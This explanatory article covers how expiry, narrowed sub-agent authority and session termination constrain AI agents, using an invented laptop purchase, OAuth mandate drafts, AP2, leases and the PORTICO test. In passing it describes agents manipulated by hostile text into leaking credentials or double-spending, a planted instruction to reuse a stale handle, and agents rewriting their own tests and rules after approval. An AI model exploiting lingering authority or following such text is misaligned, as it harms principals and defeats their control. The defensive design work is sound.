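# Mandate expiry, narrowed authority for sub-agents and session termination: how they constrain AI agents, and where they fall short

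## What an agent is given when it is authorised to act

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the steps the model selects, such as a search, a database query or a purchase. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by authors from six companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, describes this process as a loop. The program sends the model its instructions and the results so far, the model chooses a tool, and the program calls that tool and adds the result to the context. The loop repeats until the model or the program's own logic ends it.

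The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. Outside services will act for an agent only if the principal has given it some authority to use them, and three mechanisms limit that authority. Expiry ends it at a set time. Attenuation narrows it when the agent passes part of the task to another agent. Session termination stops the running agent. These mechanisms are harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software because, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out, the user states a goal and the agent chooses the operations while it runs. Two routes to the same goal may touch different data and services.

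### The laptop purchase

In this invented example, Dana, head of IT at a company, authorises an agent to buy up to 20 laptops for at most $30,000 in total, from three vendors, between 9:00 and 17:00 on one day. The agent must stay within both limits. At $1,400 each, it can buy all 20 laptops and have $2,000 left, but at $2,500 each, it can buy only 12. The agent may use two sub-agents, A and B. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or instructs to do part of its task. Each vendor runs an ordering service that can accept or refuse an order, and the company runs a server that issues credentials the three vendors have agreed to honour.

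*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parties into five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools. In this example, they are Dana, her company, the purchasing agent, sub-agents A and B, and the ordering services. The layers matter because the party that wants the laptops, the program that chooses which to buy and the service that takes the order are different, and each has access to only part of what Dana decided.

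### From consent to an accepted order

Most of the vocabulary comes from OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a user give a program access to a service without sharing a password. In OAuth terms, the agent is a client, the company's credential server is an authorization server, and a vendor's ordering service is a resource server. The credential passed between them is an access token, which the resource server checks before it carries out a request.

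Plain OAuth has no object that stands for the approved task. Each token can be valid and each request in bounds while nothing checks whether the agent is still pursuing what the user approved. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, proposes to add such an object. The proposal is one person's draft from July 2026 and not an adopted standard, but it spells out every step. Applied to Dana's purchase, the steps are these:

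1. The agent sends the authorization server a description of the task: the goal, the services it needs and an end time. It may also propose specific limits. The description goes straight to the server and not through Dana's browser, where someone could alter it, and the server treats it as an untrusted proposal all the same.
2. The server turns the description into a list of entries, each naming one service, the actions allowed there and the limits on them. In McGuinness's own example, an agent that reconciles invoices gets one entry for reading the third quarter's invoices and another for posting journal entries of up to $500. Local policy governs this translation, so two servers may derive different lists from one description.
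3. Dana reads the list and consents to it. The list is what she approves; the stated goal grants nothing by itself. The server stores the approved task as a record in the state "active" and gives the agent a code.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token. The server first checks that the record is still active. The token carries the approved list, or a narrower part of it, and names the service it is meant for. It should also be tied to a cryptographic key that the agent holds, so that a copied token is useless without the key.
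5. The agent attaches the token to an order and sends it to a vendor. The ordering service verifies the token's signature, its expiry time and the key, then compares the order with the list. It must refuse if the list contains a limit it does not understand. It need not contact the authorization server at all.

The access token in McGuinness's example lasts 300 seconds. When it expires, the agent presents a refresh token, which only the authorization server accepts. The server again checks that the record is active, then issues a new access token. An agent that kept one vendor's token fresh from 9:00 to 17:00 would use 96 access tokens on a single act of consent. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) covers consent, tokens tied to one service and refresh using existing OAuth parts, with no new endpoints.

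In step 5 the ordering service is the enforcement point, the component that can refuse a request before it takes effect. It verifies the key to establish who is asking (authentication) and compares the order with the list to establish whether that party may do this particular thing (authorization). Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should check authorization at every tool call rather than once, through a broad credential, when the agent starts. Passing one check also proves little about whether the agent should pass the next. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may read a document but has no right to send it to anyone.

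The enforcement point need not belong to the vendor. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a system, still under construction, that puts a proxy between the agent and its tools. One component of the proxy decides whether a call is allowed, and another blocks or forwards it. No language model takes part in the decision, and the proxy refuses any call that is not covered by a valid grant. The tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, so an agent cannot avoid the check by calling a tool directly.

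### Who keeps which record

Several components each hold a piece of what Dana set up.

| Term | Meaning | Where the record sits |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A revocable record of what a principal authorised an agent to do, for what purpose, within what limits and until when | The authorization server in McGuinness's design; a mandate store that the proxy consults in Racioppi's |
| Scope | A short list of words for kinds of access, such as "invoices.read" | Inside the access token |
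| Access token | A credential that a service checks before it carries out a request | The agent's program holds it; the service reads it on arrival |
| Refresh token | A credential that the authorization server exchanges for new access tokens | The agent's program holds it; the authorization server keeps its link to the mandate |
| Session | The stored running state of an agent: context, task list, connections, cached credentials | The software that runs the agent |
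| Sub-agent | An agent that another agent starts or instructs to do part of its task | The software that runs the parent; also the token, if the sub-agent obtains one of its own |

An agent's program may hold a credential, but the language model inside it should not. Kasselman and colleagues forbid the model any access to credentials because hostile text in its input could cause it to disclose them.

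A scope is the least precise item in the table. It can express "place orders" but not "at most $30,000", so a service that checks only the scope won't enforce the $30,000 limit Dana approved.

Definitions of a mandate agree that it comes from the principal but differ on its form. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires little more than a record that is created by the principal's own act of authorization and that the principal can revoke. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) defines a mandate as a statement signed by the human approver. Racioppi also defines it as a signed document, modelled on the civil-law contract under which one person acts in another's name. A signature lets a service verify a mandate without contacting anyone, but the service needs fresh information from elsewhere to know whether the principal has since withdrawn it.

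People often confuse sessions with mandates, partly because both last longer than any single token. Modern agent software can carry a session across restarts, new devices and reconnected tools. McGuinness objects in *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction* that this durability shows only that the running software survived, not that the approval did. Likewise, a mandate that is still valid doesn't show that the session is still running. Dana's mandate sits on one server and the agent's session on another machine, and a change to one doesn't alter the other unless somebody builds a link between them.

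### Permission and authority

Researchers in capability-based computer security distinguish permission from authority, which everyday English treats as the same thing. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines a program's permission as what it may do to the objects it can reach directly. The program's authority is broader and includes every effect it can cause, whether directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

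Suppose a web form has no permission to write to a file called orders.txt, but it can send messages to a logging program that appends every message it receives to that file. The form's only permission is to send those messages, but its authority includes adding any line to orders.txt. It cannot delete the file, because the logging program offers no way to request that. If a developer then changes the logging program to discard any line longer than 100 characters, the form's authority shrinks even though its permissions stay the same.

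Alan Karp, a capability researcher, made the same point in a reply to Nicol (2026) in *Permity*, a thread on the field's mailing list. A visitor to a website has no permission to read the file behind the home page, but the web server does, and it normally shows the contents to anyone who asks. Anyone who put secrets in that file, relying on its permissions to hide them, would therefore have published them.

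A list of permissions therefore gives only an outer bound on authority. Tightening the bound takes knowledge of how the programs in between behave. In Dana's case the agent has permission to submit orders to three services and none at the bank, yet an accepted order sets off the vendor's billing and the company owes money. Spending is within the agent's authority although no entry in its token mentions a bank account. The same reasoning covers sub-agents. If A holds no token but the main agent places whatever order A proposes, A has authority to buy laptops. (A program that someone has manipulated into misusing its own rights is a confused deputy, in the term that Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, take up.)

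How much access an agent gets depends heavily on how the principal hands it over. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can both copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names, and to open those files it needs the right to open any file its user could have named. The command "cat" can receive two files that are already open, in which case it needs no other access. An agent that logs in with Dana's own account is like "cp". An agent with a token limited to ordering from three vendors is much closer to "cat", though it can still trigger whatever those vendors' systems do in response.

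Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* uses "authority" to mean the legitimate right to act. This is nearly the opposite of Miller and Shapiro's sense, which covers the effects a program can cause, since a program can cause many effects it has no right to cause. Miller and Shapiro's sense is the useful one for asking what an agent can still do after its principal has lost interest in the task.

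### Three specifications

Stated as a rule that an engineer could test, each mechanism fits in a sentence.

- Expiry: once a grant's expiry time has passed, the enforcement point refuses every request made under it.
- Attenuation: the rights that a parent agent passes to a child are a subset of the parent's own.
- Session termination: the session named in the stop command stops running.

A mechanism works correctly when it meets its specification. If a vendor's service accepts an order at 17:05 on a token that expired at 17:00, expiry has not worked correctly. This is an ordinary bug, however expensive, and the remedy is to repair the service.

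The rules refer only to a clock, a list of rights and a named process, not to what Dana wants or to authority in the wide sense. Unwanted authority is authority that an agent's principal no longer wants, or never wanted, it to have. An agent can have it even when all three mechanisms work correctly. For example, Dana may learn at noon that the company has cancelled the purchase, and a vendor may accept the agent's order at 12:05. The order still passes every check because the token is in date, the order is on the list and the session is running.

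Miller and Shapiro described how desktop programs run with more authority than they need. A game of Solitaire needs to draw in its window and perhaps save a file, but it runs with all of its user's rights and could search the user's email and sell what it finds. They noted that an operating system that allows this is "functioning as specified", and blamed the specification's whole approach to access. Bucci and Lu find a similar gap in delegation, where a credential records the class of actions a system may perform but not the conditions and purposes the principal attached to them.

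Unwanted authority is also different from bad judgment. If the agent spends $30,000 on slow laptops from an approved vendor at 10:00, it has made poor use of authority that Dana wanted it to have. Racioppi leaves that problem to the principal, arguing that a mandate can limit an agent's authority but cannot make it competent. The noon cancellation is different because a component could have refused the order if the right information had reached it in time. The vendor's software has no fault to repair, so Dana's company would need a stricter rule or another mechanism beside the three, and either would cause delay, extra checks or wrongly refused purchases.

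## How a mandate is made to expire

An expiry time takes effect only when the enforcement point checks it against a clock. Here, the enforcement point is a vendor's ordering service or a proxy in front of that service.

### The fields and the check

Assay's *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* (2026), a draft format for mandates that a proxy checks before every tool call, gives the fields and code for mandate expiry. The three time fields are the issue time, the earliest time of use and the expiry time, and only the issue time is compulsory. A mandate is valid from its earliest time of use up to, but not including, its expiry time. If the issuer leaves out the expiry time, the mandate never expires.

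Clocks on different machines disagree slightly, so the proxy allows a tolerance, 30 seconds by default. It refuses a request as expired when

now ≥ expiry time + tolerance

and makes the same allowance before the earliest moment of use. A mandate for 9:00 to 17:00 therefore works from 8:59:30 until 17:00:30. Revocation gets no tolerance, because the extra seconds would amount to a grace period after someone had deliberately withdrawn the mandate. Later checks of the logs get none either, so the proxy could accept an order at 17:00:20 that an auditor's software then reports as late.

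The tolerance varies by product. FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify*, the documentation for a product that checks agents' payment mandates, sets it at 300 seconds. Accepting an order at 17:04 on a mandate that ended at 17:00 would therefore be correct under FARIGATE's tolerance but a fault under Assay's default. A test of whether expiry works must first establish which tolerance applies.

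Renewable credentials also need a maximum lifetime that renewal cannot extend. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published on Cloudflare's blog, requires the issuer to recheck the original grant at each renewal and forbids it to extend the task's maximum lifetime. In his example, a bookkeeping agent has ten minutes to compare a report with two ledgers. A credential renewed in the ninth minute would still expire when the ten minutes are up.

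### What the signed record contains

Mandato, the proxy system that Racioppi describes, puts the time limit inside a signed record with eight fields. Dana's purchase could fill them like this:

| Field | What it holds | Dana's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A globally unique name for the mandate | The name a later revocation would cite |
| Principal | A person, organisation or role with a verifiable identity | Dana, as head of IT |
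| Agent | A key pair, a deployment and a model version | The purchasing agent |
| Scope | A list of grants, one for each tool or family of tools | Ordering from three vendors |
| Conditions | Limits on the surroundings, such as time of day | Orders only from the company's own servers |
| Validity window | Start and end | 9:00 to 17:00 on one day |
| Delegation policy | Whether the agent may issue sub-mandates, and how deep | Two sub-agents, one level down |
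| Signature | The principal's signature over all the other fields | Dana's |

The signature covers the validity window, so the agent can't change the expiry time without invalidating the mandate. Extending the window requires a new signature from Dana. The proxy denies any call made outside the window, and also denies the call if a mandate further up the chain has expired.

Each grant can also carry a quota, such as Racioppi's example of a total payment amount per validity window. Because the limit applies to each window, if Dana signed a second mandate for the following day, the agent would have a second $30,000 to spend. The conditions field can hold a daily time window as well, which could limit a mandate valid from Monday to Friday to office hours.

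The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed for purchases by agents, splits the record in two. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in April that Google had contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, where a group chaired by Mastercard and Visa members will develop it. According to the FIDO Alliance, version 0.2, the version described in the protocol's documentation, came out alongside the donation and added purchases made while the user is absent.

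A user who won't be present for the purchase signs two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate, which the merchant verifies, limits what the agent may buy and from whom. The payment mandate, which the companies that process the payment verify, limits the amount, the payee and the means of payment. Both contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" version of each mandate for that exact cart and presents the open and closed versions together.

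In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user's mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to one merchant. It includes an issue time and an expiry time one hour later. The agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199 sneakers 13 seconds after the issue time.

The rules are looser than the sample, because the expiry field is optional in both kinds of mandate. For open mandates, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends setting it to the smallest value that lets the agent finish the task. The verification steps in AP2's *Agent Authorization* refer to the rules of the underlying token format without naming the field. FARIGATE's software explicitly checks the issue and expiry times at every link of the chain. Unlike AP2, the Agent Authorization Envelope, an IETF (2026) draft from September, requires a validity block in every authorization.

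AP2 also keeps the time of payment separate from the expiry time. A payment mandate can include a future execution date, and without one, payment is immediate. Because expiry limits only when the agent can use the mandate, a principal who wants no payments after Friday has to set both an expiry time and the optional constraint on when payments can be made.

### Leases

Revoking a signed mandate is harder than letting it expire, because notice has to reach the vendor and may be late or lost. Designers often avoid the problem by issuing tokens with lifetimes so short that waiting for them to expire is tolerable.

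The idea goes back to file systems. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a way for workstations to keep local copies of files without reading outdated ones. The server hands out each file with a lease, a promise that nobody will change the file for a set time without the workstation's approval. With a 10-second lease, the workstation can read its copy for 10 seconds without asking the server, then has to extend the lease before reading again. If someone wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder to approve. If one has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for its lease to run out and then makes the change.

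The server can be certain that an unreachable workstation's rights have ended without exchanging any messages with it. Likewise, Dana's company can know that an old token no longer works at a vendor whose systems it cannot reach, as long as the vendor's clock is roughly right.

Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the Andrew file system, which in effect gave out leases that never ended and relied on notifying workstations of changes. If a notification failed, a workstation could keep using outdated data until it next contacted the server, which it did every ten minutes. Andrew had revocation without expiry, and the periodic check limited how long outdated data stayed in use, as a lease would have done.

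Short leases require extra messages. If *N* workstations each read a file *R* times a second and the lease lasts *t* seconds at the workstation, the server handles 2*NR* / (1 + *Rt*) extension messages a second. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on their own system, so a 10-second lease cuts these messages to about 10% of the number with no lease. Total server traffic was then only 4.5% above the level for a lease that never ends, so longer leases would have saved little more.

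Gray and Cheriton subtract the clock allowance from the lease, so the holder stops slightly early, which prevents use after the lease ends. Current token checks in Assay and FARIGATE add the allowance instead. The service then accepts requests slightly late, but it doesn't refuse an agent that still has time left.

### How long a withdrawn grant still works

Suppose a token lasts for a time *L*, the service allows a clock tolerance *s*, and the token has reached age *a* when the principal withdraws the grant. A service that checks only the token itself will accept it for another

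*L* − *a* + *s*.

The worst case is a withdrawal just after issue, when *a* is zero. A 15-minute token with 30 seconds of tolerance then works for another 15.5 minutes. If withdrawals come at random moments in a token's life, the token works for another 8 minutes on average. If Dana had cancelled at 12:01, a token issued at 12:00 would have worked until 12:15:30.

The vendor can shorten this delay by asking the issuer whether the grant is still active. To avoid a query for every order, it may reuse each answer for 60 seconds. If the grant is withdrawn just after a query, the vendor will then keep accepting it for at most about a minute. The table compares the options for one vendor over Dana's eight hours.

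| Token lifetime and check | Longest use after withdrawal | Tokens from 9:00 to 17:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, local check, 30 s tolerance | 8 hours 30 seconds | 1 |
| 1 hour, local check, 30 s tolerance | 60.5 minutes | 8 |
| 15 minutes, local check, 30 s tolerance | 15.5 minutes | 32 |
| 5 minutes, local check, 30 s tolerance | 5.5 minutes | 96 |
| 5 minutes, local check, 300 s tolerance | 10 minutes | 96 |
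| 15 minutes, status lookup reused for 60 s | About 1 minute | 32, plus up to 480 lookups |

Shortening a token's lifetime brings diminishing returns because the tolerance stays the same. FARIGATE's tolerance is 300 seconds, so it accounts for half of a five-minute token's exposure.

Status lookups also give up the main advantage of a local check, which is that the vendor can work while the issuer is offline. When a lookup fails, the vendor must either refuse the order and perhaps lose a legitimate sale, or accept it and return to the 15.5-minute exposure. Racioppi's proxy refuses once its information about revocations is older than a configured limit. In another IETF (2026) draft, from July, services must instead verify the sample agent token locally, and the token lasts an hour. A withdrawn token could therefore keep working for the rest of its hour unless news of the withdrawal reaches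 those services by another route.

None of this breaks the expiry rule, so the exposure is unwanted authority, not a bug. Reducing it requires more tokens, more lookups or more refused orders during an outage.

### What a refresh has to check

The 15.5-minute limit holds only if the agent can't obtain another token. Dana's mandate takes 32 tokens per vendor, and each refresh lets the issuer check whether she has withdrawn it. An issuer that skipped the status check in McGuinness's draft, and verified only that the refresh token was genuine and in date, would keep issuing access tokens after the noon cancellation. The agent could then keep its access for the remaining life of the refresh token, for example 30 days, plus up to 15.5 minutes for the last access token.

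Automatic refresh also extends access that nobody is using. Gray and Cheriton noticed that a workstation that extends its leases ahead of time keeps extending them for files it no longer reads. Agent software that refreshes on a timer can likewise hold a working token for a vendor the agent finished with hours ago.

The issuer has to set each token to expire at the end of its normal lifetime or the end of the mandate, whichever comes first. If the agent refreshes exactly every 15 minutes, the 32nd token runs from 16:45 to 17:00, when the mandate ends. But programs commonly refresh a little early to avoid a gap. An agent that refreshes every 14 minutes would receive its 35th token at 16:56, and a full 15-minute lifetime would carry that token to 17:11. Failing to cap the expiry is an ordinary bug that lets orders go through after the mandate has expired.

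### Counting uses instead of minutes

A time limit doesn't restrict how much an agent does before it expires. Silverlock points out that an agent with a database connection and a route to the internet could copy a table to an outside address before controls designed for human speed reacted. For purchases, a limit on the number of uses may matter more than a time limit.

Assay's format lets the issuer mark a mandate as single-use or set a maximum number of uses. The proxy keeps the count in a database. When a call arrives, the proxy looks up the call's identifier, confirms that uses remain, increases the count and records the use in one indivisible transaction, so two simultaneous calls can't both take the last use. It forwards the call to the tool only after the transaction completes. If the agent repeats a call with the same identifier, the proxy returns the original receipt and doesn't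 count the call again.

If the proxy crashes after counting a use but before sending the call, the use may be spent even though no order was placed. Counting afterwards would instead risk an order going through uncounted, which the agent could then place again.

AP2 relies more on the agent. An agent must not present an open mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Yet AP2 also treats every agent as a potential attacker, because it assumes that nobody can prevent hostile text from manipulating one. The payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to, and if they don't, a manipulated agent could spend the same mandate twice. For repeat purchases, a mandate can set a frequency, a maximum number of occurrences and a total budget, such as one payment a month for up to 12 months. Enforcing any of these limits requires a record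 of earlier payments, so a vendor that checks only the current token can't do it.

Dana's noon cancellation shows how the options differ if word of it never reaches the vendors:

- With a fixed eight-hour token, the agent can keep ordering for five more hours.
- With refreshable 15-minute tokens, it can order for at most 15.5 minutes, provided the issuer consults the mandate at each refresh.
- With a single-use grant, it can place one more order if it hasn't yet used the grant, and only until the grant expires.
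- With a limit of three uses, it can place however many orders remain, again until expiry.

Issuers can combine these. Assay's specification gives the example of a read-only mandate for searching products from 9:00 to 17:00 and a five-minute, single-use mandate for one purchase of up to $99.99. The purchase mandate also contains a fingerprint of the exact cart, so the agent can't use it to buy anything else. Assay's *Mandates*, an introduction for non-specialists, gives the example of a month for searching and an hour for buying. If Dana used the five-minute mandate and then cancelled the purchase, the agent could still browse laptops but would be unable to order one after a few minutes.

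### When the limit is too short

Shortening a mandate makes more work for the user than shortening a token. Programs carry out Dana's 32 token refreshes without her seeing them. If the mandate itself lasted 15 minutes, she would have to approve it 32 times in a day.

A mandate may also expire before the work is done. Suppose Dana allows 20 minutes, and the agent has ordered 12 of the 20 laptops when the time runs out. It can't buy the other eight, and it can't cancel a mistaken order either, because cancelling also requires authority.

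Silverlock expects frequent approvals to make people careless. He cites User Account Control, the Windows feature that asked for confirmation so often that users stopped paying attention to the prompt. He argues that an approval people always give doesn't work as a control. He also warns that those who set access policies may grant too much to avoid support tickets. A limit meant to reduce an agent's authority can therefore increase it. For example, after a few interrupted purchases, Dana might sign a mandate for a month.

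His remedy is to have a person approve a template for each kind of task, which then applies to every run. Logs show which permissions the agent never uses and which refusals keep interrupting legitimate work. A policy owner can use them to adjust the template for later runs, while the current run keeps its original limits. This suits a nightly bookkeeping job, where dozens of earlier runs show how long the work takes, but a one-off purchase has no such history.

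Some tasks have no natural length. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The sale might come tomorrow or in three months, so a user who follows the protocol's advice to choose the smallest workable expiry time has to guess. A week may be too short, but with three months the agent may still be waiting to buy long after the user has found the shoes elsewhere.

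## When the reason for a mandate ends before its expiry time

Suppose Dana's company turns out to need only 16 laptops, four fewer than her mandate allows. The agent buys them at $1,400 each and receives the last confirmation at 11:00. The mandate runs until 17:00, so for six more hours the agent can order four more with the remaining $7,600. A vendor that accepts the order has made no mistake, since the time, product and price all fit what Dana signed.

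If the company had needed all 20, the quantity limit would have stopped the purchases, as long as somebody kept count. Reading has no similar stopping point. Suppose a software team gives an agent access to a private code repository so that it can post a message when a colleague merges a particular change. The merge happens at 14:00, but the token lasts until 02:00, and the agent keeps checking the repository for those 12 hours even though it has nothing left to report.

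In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp use the term "ghost execution" for cases where valid credentials keep authorising actions after their purpose has ended. They argue that a grant should end once nothing justifies it, even if it has not expired. An expiry time only limits how long a stale grant stays usable. Renewal doesn't help either, because refreshing a token at 03:00 doesn't check whether the task approved at 09:00 is still wanted.

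Dana could revoke the mandate herself at 11:00. That would take only some attention, but she gave the job to an agent so that she wouldn't have to watch it.

### When the principal's position changes

A signed mandate still verifies after the signer leaves the company. Whether it should still count depends on whether it belonged to the signer's role or to the signer personally. Dana signed as head of IT, so if she resigns, the company may still want the laptops, and her successor can supervise the agent. If she had authorised an agent to book her own business travel, nobody would want the bookings to continue. Revoking every mandate when its signer leaves would stop the travel bookings but also interrupt the laptop purchase.

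McGuinness's draft leaves that policy to each company, but it requires a way for the user, the approver or an administrator to revoke an approved task without holding any of its tokens. The company can therefore stop Dana's agent after she has gone, as long as somebody knows the mandate exists.

Software can react to a resignation because the company closes the person's account, but it may have nothing to react to when someone steps aside from a single decision. Suppose Dana learns at 11:30, with several laptops still to buy, that her brother has become sales director at one of the three vendors. She hands the decision to the finance director. Her account, job title and signature stay the same, and the agent continues to act on her authority even though she no longer has a say in the decision.

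Only part of the mandate is stale here, since the other two vendors raise no conflict. To remove just that part, the enforcement point would have to check the vendor on each order against a register of Dana's conflicts of interest. This would add a lookup to every order, and somebody would have to keep the register current.

A principal may also become unable to make decisions. Bucci and colleagues propose that services should consider "subject agency state", meaning how far the person behind a mandate can currently direct, confirm or withdraw it. They define five states.

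| State of the person | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follow current instructions and accept new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continue on earlier instructions |
| Impaired | Take only the actions the person authorised in advance for this state; new instructions wait |
| Unresponsive | Act under a representative whom the person designated in advance |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under the designated representative, guided by the wishes the person recorded earlier |

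An ordinary token check would accept new instructions from an impaired person, but ending the mandate could also do harm. An agent that pays an unconscious person's rent should probably keep paying it, which is why the scheme transfers control in the later states.

The difficulty is detecting the state. Bucci and colleagues propose inferring it from presence, responsiveness and departures from the person's usual behaviour. They report that working implementations can do this in real time, but leave open who has the authority to make the judgment. The method requires continuous monitoring of the principal, and a wrong inference could take control away from a competent person who is only behaving unusually. Their threat model covers only the human side, and they set aside the agent's condition as an unsolved problem.

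### When the agent has changed since approval

Agents that run for weeks save notes, acquire tools and revise their own procedures, often under a grant that somebody approved before these changes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give the example of a coding agent with permission to diagnose a failing test. It stores untrusted tool output as a permanent rule, then replaces its local test routine with one that uses the network. The grant has not expired, but the user evaluated only the earlier version of the agent.

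Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant should fix two things when the user approves it. A "transition envelope" lists the kinds of change the grant may survive. If any other kind occurs, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action looks harmless. An "effect ceiling", *B*, is the set of effects the grant can ever allow. If the software proposes the authority *P*′ at some moment, the monitor activates only the part that lies within the ceiling:

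*P* = *P*′ ∩ *B*.

Active authority may shrink at any time, but it may grow only on specified evidence, such as a run of passed tests, and never past *B*, the ceiling the user approved. Only the user can set a new ceiling, because an agent often produces the evidence of its own reliability.

They also prove that changes in the agent cannot take it past the ceiling. An action's effects lie within the effects requested, which lie within *P*, which lies within *B*. The proof assumes that the monitor sees every protected effect, that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that no action does more than its request indicates. A tool update that adds a network call not indicated in the request would violate the last assumption.

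They sort the changes a monitor should watch for into six overlapping classes:

- the model, instructions, skills or memory that control the agent's choices;
- its tools, credentials and network access;
- the sub-agents it uses;
- the phase of the task, such as a move from testing code to releasing it;
- outside content that becomes a lasting instruction;
- the sandbox, approval rules or logging that made the grant safe in the first place.

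The work can enter a new phase without any change in the agent. The same model with the same tools can do more damage when releasing code than when testing it.

Simpler checks are either too strict or too lax. A grant tied to an exact fingerprint of the agent would be cancelled whenever the agent saved a note, while one tied to the list of tools would remain valid despite new memories or phases. The model version in Racioppi's mandate would show a switch of model but not, by itself, a new rule in the agent's memory. Dana's envelope might allow saved notes about prices and rule out a new model or payment tool, but someone would have to decide when a note about prices has become an instruction.

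Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often old grants survive such changes or how often harmless changes would suspend a useful agent. They suggest replaying tasks with controlled changes to find out.

### PORTICO: ending access when a subtask ends

The authority in these examples covers a whole task, but an agent may need part of it for only a few minutes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested PORTICO, a system that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. It gives the agent temporary access and withdraws that access when the subtask ends.

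In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to one file, the API file, and carry it through to a second, the serialization file. The sequence runs as follows:

1. Before the run, someone writes a contract. It lists the files available from the start, the files the agent may request, the forbidden resources and the events that end temporary access.
2. The agent starts with the API file, its test file and the test command. When it tries to read some packaging notes, PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids them.
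3. The agent requests the serialization file. PORTICO looks for a rule in the contract that covers the request in the current phase. If it finds one, it creates handles, which are references that work only for this task, this file, this kind of access and this grant. The request itself reads nothing.
4. On its next turn, the agent sees the handles among its tools and uses them to read and edit the file.
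5. The tests pass. PORTICO launched the test process itself, so it trusts the result and closes the grant. The handles disappear from the agent's tools.
6. If the agent tries an old handle anyway, PORTICO refuses before anything happens. Access to the file now requires a new grant, which in turn requires a fresh trusted event, such as a new phase or a person's approval.

PORTICO allows an action only if no general ban covers it, the phase permits it, and it uses either initial access or a grant that is still open. The model's announcement that the subtask is complete has no effect on a grant. PORTICO doesn't erase anything from the model's context, so the file's name and contents may remain there after the agent can no longer open the file.

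To isolate the effect of withdrawing grants, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that started with the same access and issued the same grants at the same turns but never withdrew them.

| Attempt after the subtask ended | Succeeded with PORTICO | Succeeded without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file again | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Writing through an old handle, fixed scripts | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
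| File writes, version-control changes and network calls, scripted agent | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The same three kinds of action, live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never withdraws a handle will accept it later. They confirm that PORTICO enforces its rule, but don't show how often agents misuse leftover access. In the live-model runs, the model received a planted instruction to reuse the handle. The file-reading runs are more informative. Both systems completed all ten and stayed within the contract, so withdrawing access didn't reduce task completion there.

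In a supplementary test on real software projects, however, PORTICO completed only 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the system without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or gave the agent no trusted way to regain it, and some models didn't ask again. On 37 other coding tasks, each run five times, PORTICO finished 161 of 185 runs, against 180 for a fixed list of permitted tools and paths. The fixed list sometimes let the agent go outside the contract, which PORTICO never did. A version of PORTICO with no way to request extra files succeeded in only 21% of runs, so most of its usefulness depended on temporary grants.

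Another test used a version that left every handle visible to the agent but kept PORTICO's checks at the moment of action. This version also blocked all the stale actions, so the protection came from the checks, not from hiding handles. Hiding handles reduced forbidden attempts from 84 to 67 in one group of tests, but in another group PORTICO recorded more attempts than the version with visible handles, 48 against 39.

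The tests were small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs as checks of reproducibility rather than independent samples. Most tests used one model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. A supplement with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 covered three tasks. Fourteen tasks on real Python projects showed no safety difference between the six set-ups, because all of them, including one with full access, finished every task without a violation.

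PORTICO's guarantee also holds only if every tool call passes through it and its catalogue correctly identifies what each call does, which is hard for a shell command that can touch many files. If several calls run at once, PORTICO must check the handle again immediately before the effect. The contract must also be correct, because PORTICO enforces mistaken permissions too. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

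### A record of purpose

PORTICO can close a grant because it receives a trusted signal that the tests have passed. Dana's vendors receive no comparable signal when the company has enough laptops. The proposed remedy is a mandate service that records why an agent has its authority, what must remain true while it works, and which events end the task. Services check this record during the work as well as at the start.

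The idea comes from research on usage control. In 2004, Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, observed that traditional systems decide whether to allow access when someone requests it and then seldom reconsider. They added checks that continue during use. With *s* for the user, *o* for the resource, *r* for the right and ATT for the attributes of each, the two kinds of check are:

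allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

Under the first rule, a system may allow access only if the advance check, preA, succeeds. Under the second, it stops access whenever the ongoing check, onA, fails. In one example, at most ten people may use a resource at once. When an eleventh arrives, the system ends the access of whoever started earliest. It does so because circumstances have changed, even though that person has broken no rule and their right hasn't expired.

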